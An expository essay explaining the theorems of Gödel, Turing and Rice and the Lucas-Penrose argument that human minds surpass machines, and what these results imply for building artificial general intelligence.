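# Gödel, the halting problem and the design of general intelligence

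## What Gödel, Turing and Rice proved

Between 1931 and 1953, three mathematicians proved that no single mechanical method can answer every question of certain kinds. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a machine can list can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever finish. Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs compute.

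Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, would presumably be a program too, and it would have to reason about arithmetic and about other programs. These theorems limit its design only if a working AGI must do exactly what one of them proves impossible, so the precise wording of each theorem matters.

### Algorithms, machines and formal systems

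An algorithm is a method, such as long division, that a person could follow by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists four conditions: the method has finitely many exact instructions, it produces its result after finitely many steps, a person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity.

This is still informal, and proving that a task has no algorithm requires a precise account of what counts as one. Turing (1936) gave that account in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* by describing a simple machine. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited paper tape divided into squares, which it reads one at a time. Its current state and the symbol on the square determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left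 or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square between digits. It has four states. The first prints 0 and moves right, the second moves right, the third prints 1 and moves right, and the fourth moves right and returns to the first.

Turing then showed how to write any machine's table of instructions as a single whole number (47 digits long for the machine just described). He also designed a universal machine, which reads such a description from its tape and does whatever the described machine would do. So a program is also data that another program, or the same one, can take as input, and the halting proof relies on this.

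A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and an algorithm must be able to check whether a given sequence of formulas is a correct proof. A computer can therefore list everything the system proves by going through all strings of symbols in order of length and printing the last line of each one that passes the check. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, sound if it proves only truths, and complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

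The Church-Turing thesis, named for the logician Alonzo Church as well as Turing, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every algorithm in the informal sense. Turing argued for it in 1936 by examining how a human clerk, then called a "computer", calculates with a pencil. The clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind, so a machine can copy each step. Turing thought that all such arguments were appeals to intuition, and most logicians have agreed that the thesis does not admit of strict proof, though Saul Kripke and a few others dispute this. Judging by the literature, I think people are persuaded more by the fact that very different definitions, including Church's lambda calculus, the recursive functions of Gödel and Jacques Herbrand, and register machines, all yield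 exactly the same class of functions.

The Church-Turing thesis is about people who calculate by rote. Writers often confuse it with the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version of this physical claim in 1985. In their wiki article *Church-Turing thesis*, Sevilla Molina and Rogstad move from one claim to the other in consecutive sentences, explaining "effectively computable" as computable "by physical means".

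In theory, a machine could compute things that a human clerk following rules cannot. A machine that took half as long over each step as over the one before would finish infinitely many steps in twice the time of its first step, and could then report whether any given ordinary program halts. Nobody knows how to build one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether real physics permits any machine that can compute more than a Turing machine. For AGI the distinction matters little as long as designers use digital computers, whose programs a Turing machine can follow. Exotic hardware could escape the theorems only if physics does permit a more powerful machine, and Turing's analysis of clerks is no evidence either way.

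### The halting theorem

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

Suppose someone offers a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns an answer, and always the right one: True if program `p` eventually stops on input `x`, False if it runs for ever. A programmer can then write this:

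```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass        # loop for ever
    else:
        return          # stop at once
```

The program `contrary` takes the text of some program `p`, uses the tester to check whether `p` would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Suppose `contrary` is given its own text. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns True, `contrary` loops forever, so the tester was wrong. If it returns False, `contrary` stops at once, so the tester was wrong again. By assumption the tester always returns one or the other, so no such tester exists. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, meaning one that builds a case which does the opposite of what a given system predicts for it.

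Turing asked whether a machine goes on printing digits forever, rather than whether it halts, and proved that no machine can decide this in every case. He called machines that do so "circle-free". He set aside a quick proof by contradiction because it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". In the proof he preferred, a machine works through the whole numbers in turn and uses the supposed tester to pick out those that describe circle-free machines. It copies the first digit printed by the first such machine, the second digit printed by the second, and so on. Eventually it reaches its own number. Its instructions then amount to "calculate the digit that you are now calculating", so it never gets any further, although the tester had classified it as circle-free. Turing then showed that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0, and from this that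 no algorithm can decide which formulas of first-order logic have proofs. This last problem, posed by David Hilbert, is the *Entscheidungsproblem* of Turing's title.

The short proof needs to assume both that the tester always returns an answer and that the answer is always right. If the tester doesn't always have to return an answer, it is easy to write. For example, it can run `p` on `x` and return True if the run ends. This tester is never wrong, but it returns nothing when the run goes on forever.

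When `contrary` runs on its own text using a cautious tester of this kind, the tester cannot return True or False, because either answer would be wrong and the tester is never wrong. It therefore returns nothing, and `contrary` never halts because it keeps waiting for an answer. Anyone who knows that the tester is reliable can work out that `contrary` never halts, but the tester cannot return that answer.

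### Incompleteness

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, applies to any formal system that is consistent, has axioms that an algorithm can list, and contains a certain amount of arithmetic. The language of such a system includes a statement that the system neither proves nor refutes.

Seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication provide enough arithmetic for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. Each of the theorem's conditions is necessary. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is trivially complete. The set of all true statements of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no algorithm can list it. Some theories are complete because they contain too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply, such as the theory of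 whole numbers with addition alone and Euclidean geometry in Alfred Tarski's formulation.

A form of the theorem follows from the halting proof in a few lines. Suppose a formal system F can express statements such as "program p halts on input x" and proves no false statement of this kind. A tester could list the proofs of F one by one, returning True if it finds a proof that p halts on x and False if it finds a proof that p never does. If F were complete, the tester would always find one of the two proofs, and so would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, F is incomplete.

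The proof-listing tester is a cautious tester, so it is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. The version of `contrary` that uses it therefore runs for ever on its own text, which is an example of a true statement that F does not prove. Adding that statement as an axiom gives a stronger system, but the same argument applies to it with a new tester and a new `contrary`. The argument assumes slightly more than consistency, because a consistent system might still prove that a program halts when it actually runs for ever. Rosser's improvement removes the extra assumption.

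Gödel worked directly with arithmetic. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "F proves this formula" becomes a statement about whole numbers, and then constructed a sentence G for which

F proves: G if and only if F does not prove G.

If F proved G, then F would also prove that it proves G, since checking a proof is a routine calculation that F can reproduce. F would then also prove not-G, by the equivalence. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

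The second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out that last piece of reasoning inside F, which takes a little more arithmetic than the first theorem requires. F then proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, and it has just turned out that a consistent F does not. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. (Löb's theorem of 1955 is a close relative, about when a system can prove that its own proofs are trustworthy.)

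A statement that F cannot prove is always provable in some other system, if only one that adopts it as an axiom. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misunderstanding that Gödel found truths nobody can ever prove. This doesn't settle whether we should believe the other system. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency, but Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 with a form of induction that goes beyond those axioms.

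The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a web essay called *Gödel's Theorem*, last updated in 2025, plays down the result further. He points out that the theorem concerns deduction from axioms, which is not a common way of reasoning even in the sciences. That seems right, and it matters for AGI, because a program that learns from data, makes guesses and takes some of them back does not have a fixed list of theorems for Gödel's result to apply to. Turing's result still applies, though, because `contrary` defeats any program offered as a perfect halting tester, however that program reaches its answers. Shalizi also dismisses the argument, made by J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, that Gödel's theorem shows human minds surpass every machine.

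### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that questions about a program's input-output behaviour are normally undecidable, as halting is. No algorithm decides, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. In Rice's words, "no nontrivial class is completely recursive", where "completely recursive" roughly means decidable.

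No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it adds two numbers correctly. Given any program p and input x, we can write a new program q that accepts two numbers, runs p on x and, if that run ends, discards the result and returns the sum of the two numbers. This q adds correctly if p halts on x, and otherwise never returns anything. An algorithm that could recognise every correct adder would therefore settle whether p halts on x, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every p and x.

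Nothing here depends on addition. Put in its place any program that has the property in question, and the same construction works, provided that a program which never answers lacks the property. (If the silent program has it, apply the argument to the opposite property.)

Rice's theorem would be false without its restriction to input-output behaviour, because some other properties of programs are decidable. We can decide whether a program contains a loop instruction by reading its text, and whether it stops within a million steps on a particular input by running it for that many steps. The theorem covers neither property, because two programs with the same input-output behaviour can differ in either one.

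### Kolmogorov complexity

The limits apply to quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, since a one-line program can print them. A million digits generated by coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity near a million bits, because no much shorter program can produce them. Switching programming languages changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Kolmogorov complexity is an attractive measure of simplicity, and some formal definitions of ideal intelligence use it.

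No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If one could, a program could use it to go through all strings in order of length, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds one million bits. Such a string exists because there are more strings than programs of a million bits or fewer. If the search program, including the complexity calculator, were 20,000 bits long, it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the calculator were longer, the threshold could still be set above the length of the whole program, because writing a larger threshold adds only a few bits.

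### One method for every case

All of these results have the same logical form, which people who apply them to AI often get backwards. Turing proved that for every algorithm, there is some case of the halting problem on which it fails. The case depends on the algorithm, and there is no single case on which they all fail.

Only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable in Turing's sense, never a single yes-or-no question. Any particular program either halts on a given input or does not. If one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them gives the right answer. This holds even for famous open problems. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it is simple to write a program that looks for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. One of the two trivial programs already gives the right answer to whether that search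 halts, but nobody knows which one, and the halting theorem does not help to find out.

Turing drew the same distinction. He considered the infinite sequence of digits that records which numbers describe circle-free machines. He remarked that, as far as anyone knew, it might be possible to calculate any chosen number of its digits, but "not by a uniform process", and that each stretch might need an essentially new method.

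A problem can be undecidable in general while many of its special cases are solvable, and number theory has a good example. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a procedure to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed the proof that no algorithm does this for all equations. Koymans and Pagano (2026), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, write that number theorists have since kept developing algorithms for special classes of equations, and that equations in just two unknowns are widely believed to be decidable.

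These are also worst-case results. They guarantee that hard cases exist but don't establish how common they are. Every halting tester fails on infinitely many cases. If one failed on only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers would fix it, and the fixed tester would contradict Turing's theorem. But infinitely many failures can still be a tiny share of the programs that anyone wants to test.

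Undecidable problems and unprovable statements are often confused, partly because logicians call both "undecidable". An undecidable problem is a class of questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case, such as whether a given program halts. An unprovable statement is a single sentence, such as Gödel's G, that a given system cannot prove. The system has to be named because another system may prove the same sentence.

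A quantity is limit-computable if an algorithm can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, even if nothing signals that it has settled. Halting is limit-computable. An algorithm can start with the answer "no", run the program, and change the answer to "yes" if the program stops. The answer changes at most once and ends up right, but a "no" doesn't show whether it is final. Kolmogorov complexity is also limit-computable. An algorithm can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and record the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. That length never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but nothing signals when it has. For a designer who can accept provisional answers, this limit is much milder than the word "uncomputable" suggests.

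Some problems are decidable but can take too long to solve in practice. A formula of propositional logic joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". It is a logical truth if it is true for every assignment of true and false to those statements. A truth table can decide this by checking every assignment, but with n statements it has 2ⁿ rows. At 300 statements that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no computer will ever write them out. The theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice leave open whether a quicker method exists.

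## The argument that human minds surpass every machine

The theorems of Gödel and Turing limit every program. Some philosophers and mathematicians have argued that the theorems do not limit people, so a person can do something no computer ever will. If they are right, no program can match people completely. Whether that would also rule out AGI depends on how much else people use this ability for.

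### Turing's mathematical objection

The argument is almost as old as the theorems. In a version from 1941, the logician Emil Post wrote that once someone has built a machine, we "could prove a theorem it does not prove" (quoted in Cooper, 2012, *The Incomputable Alan Turing*).

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called this the mathematical objection and tried to answer it. The same paper introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a person from a machine by exchanging typed messages with both. Turing based the objection on his own theorem, because Gödel's is about formal systems and applies to machines only indirectly. In his example, a questioner gives a machine that answers yes-or-no questions a description of a second machine, related to the first in a certain simple way, and asks whether the second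 will ever answer "Yes" to anything. The first machine will give a wrong answer or none at all, for the same reason that no halting tester can judge the program `contrary` correctly. A person who knows how the two machines are related can tell that any definite answer from the first must be wrong. Turing admitted that this produces a feeling of superiority.

Turing's short reply was that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of the limits that apply to machines. He thought the objection deserved a fuller answer, so he added two points. People often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to be pleased when a machine does. And a person who answers a question that defeats one machine has outdone only that machine, since another machine could answer it.

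Turing had already discussed the problem in February 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society. His example was a machine that separates the provable formulas of a logical system from the unprovable ones. For some systems no machine can do this with certainty, so a machine that never errs must sometimes fail to answer. The objection is that a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. He argued that mathematicians blunder when they try new techniques, and we forgive them and give them another chance. We could let a machine sometimes give a wrong answer instead of none, and he thought we should then be just as lenient with it. He concluded that if a machine "is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

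People often quote this remark, and it is easy to read too much into it. The theorems show that a machine which never gives a wrong answer must leave some questions of the relevant kind unanswered, but not that mistakes make a machine clever. Panigrahy and Sharan have since proved a modern relative of that result. Turing himself noted that the theorems imply nothing about how much intelligence a machine can display if it makes no pretence at infallibility.

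In his 1950 paper, Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a part fails and the machine departs from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which the machine follows its design and types out something false. A program that generalises from experience will sometimes make errors of conclusion however well its hardware works.

Scholars disagree about how much Turing conceded to the objection. Cooper stresses a 1939 paper in which Turing divided mathematical reasoning into ingenuity and intuition, and holds that Turing never implied that a standard, unaided Turing machine could model the human mind. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that Turing's replies are straightforward. The passages from 1947 and 1950 fit this view, because in them Turing asks us to judge people and machines by the same standard and does not rely on any theory of intuition.

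### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the objection its best-known form. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that minds cannot be machines, in roughly these steps:

1. A machine applies a definite set of rules to definite starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that models the mind must produce the truths of simple arithmetic, because minds can, and it must be consistent, because minds fundamentally are.
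3. By Gödel's theorem, the machine's formal system therefore has a Gödel sentence G that it cannot prove.
4. Anyone who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. So for every machine there is a truth that a mind can produce and the machine cannot, and no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas allowed the machine to contain a randomising device, such as a counter of radium decays, provided that the device chose only among steps that the rules permit. A machine may pick at random which theorem of Euclid to prove next, but if it may also pick an invalid method of proof, it is no longer a model of a reasoner.

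Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospective essay with the same title as the original, granted that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more naturally to machines. He had chosen Gödel's because it raises questions of truth. His argument depends on a person recognising that G is true, and the halting theorem by itself does not involve recognising truths.

Turing's point about one machine at a time did not trouble Lucas, because he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, and he thought a single difference, however small, was enough to show they are not. He described the dispute as a game in which the mechanist (someone who holds that the mind is a machine) moves first by specifying a machine. Lucas then finds something it cannot do. The mechanist may revise the machine, but the revised machine has a new Gödel sentence, so Lucas always has another move.

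One reply is to program the machine to add its own Gödel sentence as an axiom, then the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on for ever. A program can do this because constructing a Gödel sentence is a routine calculation. Lucas pointed out that the system with all these axioms is still incomplete. A finite rule generates the axioms, so a person who takes that rule into account can construct a Gödel sentence for the whole system.

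But the machine can take that step too, and start again from there. Logicians count such rounds with ordinal numbers, which continue beyond the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1 and so on. Turing's 1939 paper studied formal systems extended in this way. As Cooper recounts, Turing obtained a hierarchy of systems that contains a proof of every true statement that amounts to "every whole number passes this mechanical test". Gödel sentences have this form. The difficulty is that each stage needs a notation for its ordinal, and no algorithm can tell in every case which notations are genuine, a task Turing left to intuition.

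Lucas's argument works against every machine only if people can recognise genuine notations for ever larger ordinals, without limit. I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, raised this difficulty in 1967. Mathematicians do invent new ways of naming large ordinals, but each one takes fresh effort, and there is no evidence that they could keep inventing them forever.

### Knowing that the system is consistent

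Lucas's argument depends mostly on its fourth step, that we can see G to be true. The proof of the second incompleteness theorem showed that a formal system F of the relevant kind proves "if F is consistent, then G". A machine that works in F can therefore produce this conditional just as a person can. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove G without this condition. A person who asserts G outright needs to know that F is consistent.

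Lucas recognized this. He wrote that only the conditional can be formally proved, and that for the rest we must examine the machine and see whether it appears consistent.

Judging whether an arbitrary machine's formal system is consistent is as hard as the halting problem. A program can list the theorems of F and stop if it finds a contradiction, and F is consistent exactly when that program never stops. Anyone who could judge the consistency of every formal system could therefore do something that no algorithm can do. Lucas cannot assume that people have this ability, because whether they do is the question in dispute.

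Experts have also misjudged whether formal systems are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed evident to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. Alonzo Church published a new foundation for logic in 1932, and two of his students, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, proved it inconsistent three years later. We have much better grounds for trusting Peano arithmetic, which is short and familiar. A formal system that captured everything a mathematician can do would be long and unfamiliar, and nobody could tell whether it was consistent by reading its rules.

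In later work Lucas tried to shift this burden to his opponent. He argued that an inconsistent machine is no model of the mind, so the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency, and Lucas can then assert G. But if the machine is also told that F is consistent, it can combine this with the conditional it has already proved and derive G.

Lucas replied that a machine cannot take such a fact into account "without thereby becoming a different machine". This is true if "machine" means a fixed list of axioms, but a computer that receives the fact as input still has the same program afterwards, much as mathematicians remain the same people when they learn something from a colleague. The weakness comes from the claim that each machine corresponds to one formal system. That is plausible for a machine cut off from new information, but Turing had insisted in 1947 that an intelligent machine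 must have contact with human beings.

### Mistakes and corrections

Because people contradict themselves, the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that we may be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas answered that people are "not so much inconsistent as fallible", since our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policy. He argued that if we were inconsistent systems, we would be content to assert anything, whereas we withdraw one half of a contradiction when we notice it. He also considered machines that suppress contradictions, for example by rejecting whichever of two conflicting results has the longer proof, but dismissed them as arbitrary and irrational.

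That is a fair description of people, but it undermines Lucas's argument. Lucas claimed that Gödel's results would still apply to a fallible machine that corrects itself. The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed roughly this kind of machine, which would adopt unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture as provisional axioms and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that the machine would still follow rules when it accepted and dropped axioms, so one could construct a Gödel sentence for it.

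Gödel's theorem, however, applies only if an algorithm can list the axioms, a condition Lucas gives in a footnote. A program that sometimes retracts statements can list everything it has ever accepted, but there may be no algorithm that lists the statements it accepts and never retracts. If there is none, the theorem does not apply to those statements.

A simple program can treat every formal system as consistent until it finds a contradiction, searching all the systems side by side, a few steps at a time. Like the limit-computable procedure for halting, it is eventually right about each system. From "F is consistent" it can derive F's Gödel sentence, so it eventually accepts, and keeps, the Gödel sentence of every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, which Lucas thought no machine could do.

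The program can never establish that a favourable verdict is final, but Lucas claimed no more than this for people. In his account, our system of arithmetic is consistent "to the best of our knowledge and belief", and we would recast it if we found a contradiction. The program will fail to handle a more complicated diagonal sentence about what it will permanently accept, but Lucas gives no reason to think that people would do better with the corresponding sentence about themselves.

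### A sentence for Lucas

Whiteley (1962), in a reply also titled *Minds, Machines and Godel*, objected to settling the nature of the mind by "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He turned the trick on its author with this sentence:

Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he contradicts himself. He therefore cannot consistently assert it, which is what the sentence states, so it is true. Everyone else can assert it without difficulty, but nobody would infer from this that other people have minds of a higher kind than his.

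Defenders of Lucas have replied that he can still recognise that the sentence is true, because he understands why he cannot assert it. Perhaps so, but if recognising a truth is different from asserting it, we should allow machines the same distinction. A machine may represent statements as true that it does not print in its official list of theorems. The analogy is not exact, because Whiteley's sentence is in English and names a person, while a Gödel sentence is a statement of arithmetic. But it is close enough to show that a sentence built to defeat one particular reasoner is poor evidence that the reasoner lacks a general ability.

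### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel claimed less than Lucas did. In a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, he considered every mathematical statement that the human mind could ever prove, leaving aside limits of time and memory. Suppose that some machine could list all of these statements. Since they are all provable, they are all true, and therefore consistent. The incompleteness theorem implies that the list omits some true statement of arithmetic. Its negation is false, so the list omits that too. Human reasoning could then never settle whether the statement is true.

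Either no machine can list everything the human mind can prove, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable for us, or possibly both. Gödel leaned towards the first. He shared the optimism of David Hilbert, who declared in 1930 that there are no unsolvable problems, but he did not claim that his theorem established this. Commentators who count him as an early supporter of Lucas's argument overlook the second possibility.

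Gödel's disjunction concerns an ideal mathematician who never tires, forgets or dies. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro has questioned whether the idea of "everything such a mathematician could prove" is definite enough to support the argument. An AGI would have to match real people, and the disjunction implies very little about them.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf examined Lucas's reasoning and concluded that we may well be machines, but if we are, we cannot know which ones. To construct my own Gödel sentence, I would need a description of my own program. Even with the right description, I might be unable to establish that it was mine, or that the program proves only truths.

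Logicians later confirmed that this position is coherent. William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that, under standard principles about knowledge, an ideal reasoner cannot know that it is any particular machine. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that the same reasoner can consistently know that it is some machine or other. In 2018 Peter Koellner used these results in a study of the whole debate. He found that spelling out the principles governing truth and provability makes it possible to prove Gödel's disjunction, and also to show that Lucas's arguments and Penrose's early ones fail to establish its first half.

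Benacerraf's conclusion does not prevent engineers from building an AGI, since they can build things they do not fully understand. When Turing asked in 1950 whether machines can think, he wanted the question to cover a machine that works even though its makers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used largely experimental methods.

### Penrose's versions

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989, applying it to mathematicians as a group rather than to an individual. He reasoned that because mathematicians can convince one another by argument, any algorithm they use to judge truth must be one they all share. They could then construct the algorithm's Gödel sentence and see that it is true, although the algorithm cannot establish it. This again assumes that they could identify the algorithm and know that it was sound.

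*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) reaches the more guarded conclusion that mathematicians do not ascertain truth by means of a *knowably sound* algorithm. The proof relies on the earlier point about cautious testers. If we know that an algorithm for recognising programs that never halt is sound, we also know that the version of `contrary` built on it runs for ever, although the algorithm can never establish this.

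The reasoning is correct, but it doesn't rule out that mathematicians use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one whose soundness they cannot establish. Penrose argued against both possibilities. He accepted that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but they can correct them, and he was interested only in what they regard as unassailable after correction. He also doubted that natural selection could have produced a sound algorithm too complicated to understand, since proving theorems did not help our ancestors survive. Neither argument is strong. Frege's axioms looked secure to an expert who had examined them for years, yet they were inconsistent. And evolution need not have produced an algorithm specifically for mathematics, because people with a general ability to learn could pick up mathematics later, from teachers and by trial and error.

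Penrose's book also contains a subtler argument, meant to avoid the demand that anyone inspect a system and find it sound. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning amounts to a formal system F. The mathematician doesn't need to know this, but can consider what would follow if it were so:

1. She knows that her own reasoning is sound, so if she is F, then F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F together with the extra axiom "I am F". If she is F, then F′ is sound as well.
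3. So if she is F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. But she has just derived that Gödel sentence from "I am F" by her own reasoning, which is what F′ is supposed to capture. So F′ does prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so she is not F. Since F could be any system, she is not a machine.

The philosopher David Chalmers, discussing the book in 1995, judged this the most interesting of Penrose's arguments and traced its problem to the claim that Ada knows her own reasoning to be sound. That claim alone leads to a contradiction. Suppose Ada knows that everything she establishes beyond doubt is true, and let S be the sentence "Ada never establishes S beyond doubt". If she established S, it would be true, so she would not have established it. Therefore she never establishes S, which means S is true. Ada can follow this reasoning, and it uses only things she knows,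 so she has established S after all.

This derivation doesn't assume that Ada is a machine. The same contradiction would follow whatever physics her brain used, and even if she were an immaterial soul. The derivation is a more rigorous version of Whiteley's joke. If the assumption that we know ourselves to be sound is inconsistent for every kind of reasoner, a contradiction derived from it cannot show that we aren't machines.

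A defender of Penrose's argument could restrict the statements to which words such as "true" and "know" apply. Shapiro found in 2003 that the usual restrictions either break Penrose's chain of reasoning or rely on assumptions that a mechanist can reject. In a second 2018 paper, Koellner built a system in which statements may refer to their own truth and provability, as Penrose's argument requires, and the argument failed there too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the incompleteness theorems, there is now wide agreement that arguments of this kind fail, though critics disagree about where.

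### Human brains as an existence proof

The failure of these arguments does not prove that brains are computers. Many people who work on AI argue more directly that people are physical systems with general intelligence, so no theorem can forbid a physical system with human-level intelligence.

This is a good reply to anyone who claims that incompleteness or undecidability makes general intelligence impossible. As far as anyone knows, people cannot solve the halting problem, yet they can think. But their example supports AGI on digital computers only if the relevant processes in the brain are computable, at least to a good enough approximation. Turing's analysis of clerks does not establish that they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, neither Turing nor any other logician of the time seriously investigated the physics of carrying out the steps.

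An approximation of the brain may well be enough for a machine to imitate people. Turing discussed the objection that a digital computer moves in discrete steps, while the nervous system is continuous, so a tiny change in an incoming impulse can make a large difference to the outgoing one. He compared the brain with a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine of his day. A digital computer could not predict exactly what figure the analyser would print for π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Likewise, a computer that imitates people has to give the right sort of answer, but not necessarily the same answer as a particular brain.

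Randomness in the brain would not help the opponents of AGI either. An infinite random sequence of digits is almost certainly uncomputable, meaning that no program prints it. But in 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed that a machine that can toss a fair coin cannot reliably solve any yes-or-no problem that an ordinary machine cannot. To have an advantage over computers, the brain would need a process that is both uncomputable and useful.

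Physics offers a few possible sources of uncomputable behavior. Cooper describes a result by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards in which a differential equation with computable boundary conditions has an uncomputable solution. He also mentions Georg Kreisel's 1970 suggestion that repeated collision experiments, related to the problem of three bodies moving under gravity, might compute a function that no Turing machine can. In Cooper's account, infinities in nature would make such cases possible. These are mathematical possibilities, and nobody has shown that any of them plays a part in the brain.

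Penrose looked to quantum mechanics, which describes change in two ways. Between measurements a system evolves smoothly according to an equation that a computer can follow. At a measurement its state appears to collapse to one of several possibilities, and standard theory gives only the probabilities. Penrose proposed that collapse is a physical event caused by gravity. When a mass is in a superposition of two positions, he suggested, the superposition lasts for a time of about

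τ ≈ ħ / E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is a gravitational energy that grows with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he located the process in microtubules, protein filaments inside nerve cells.

This would support the conclusion that minds surpass machines only if several claims were true. Gravity would have to cause superpositions to collapse. In 2020 physicists at the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy reported that they had looked for the faint radiation predicted by the simplest model of such collapse and had not found it, though other versions of the idea remain viable. The superpositions would also have to last long enough to affect nerve cells. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that in microtubules they would vanish within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons work in thousandths of a second.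 Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times, though still well short of a thousandth of a second.

The gap is even wider on computability. Penrose needs the outcome of a collapse to be neither random nor computable, but he has no equation that implies this. He also needs the brain to use these outcomes to lead mathematicians to truths, and no existing theory explains how it would do so.

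Even a complete theory of this kind would face a difficulty from the argument itself. In 1939 Turing introduced the oracle machine, an ordinary machine with a device added to answer a question that no algorithm can answer, such as whether a given program halts. If the brain contained one, the construction of `contrary` would still apply. Oracle machines cannot solve their own halting problem, and each has its own version of a Gödel sentence. If Lucas's reasoning showed that people are not computers, it would also show that they are not oracle machines, or anything else with a precise specification. Penrose recognised in 1994 that his argument extends this far. An argument that excludes every definite mechanism gives no particular support to uncomputable physics, and it is hard to see what physical theory of the brain could satisfy it.

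Even if brains exploit uncomputable physics, a program could in principle reproduce human behaviour, though only in a trivial sense. In one lifetime a person can receive only finitely many distinguishable inputs and give finitely many distinguishable responses. A finite table could therefore pair every possible history of inputs with a suitable response, and a program could look up the responses. No one could build the table, because it would be far larger than the universe. The practical consequence of uncomputable physics in the brain would be that no program of manageable size imitates people well. Neither Gödel's theorem nor Turing's gives any reason to believe that. If brains did use such physics, the existence of people would still show that AGI is physically possible, but engineers might need hardware that exploits the same physics.

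### What the argument would mean for AGI

If Lucas were right despite all this, two views would be false, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. One is that the human mind is a computer. The other, often called strong AI, is that a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a person is possible in principle.

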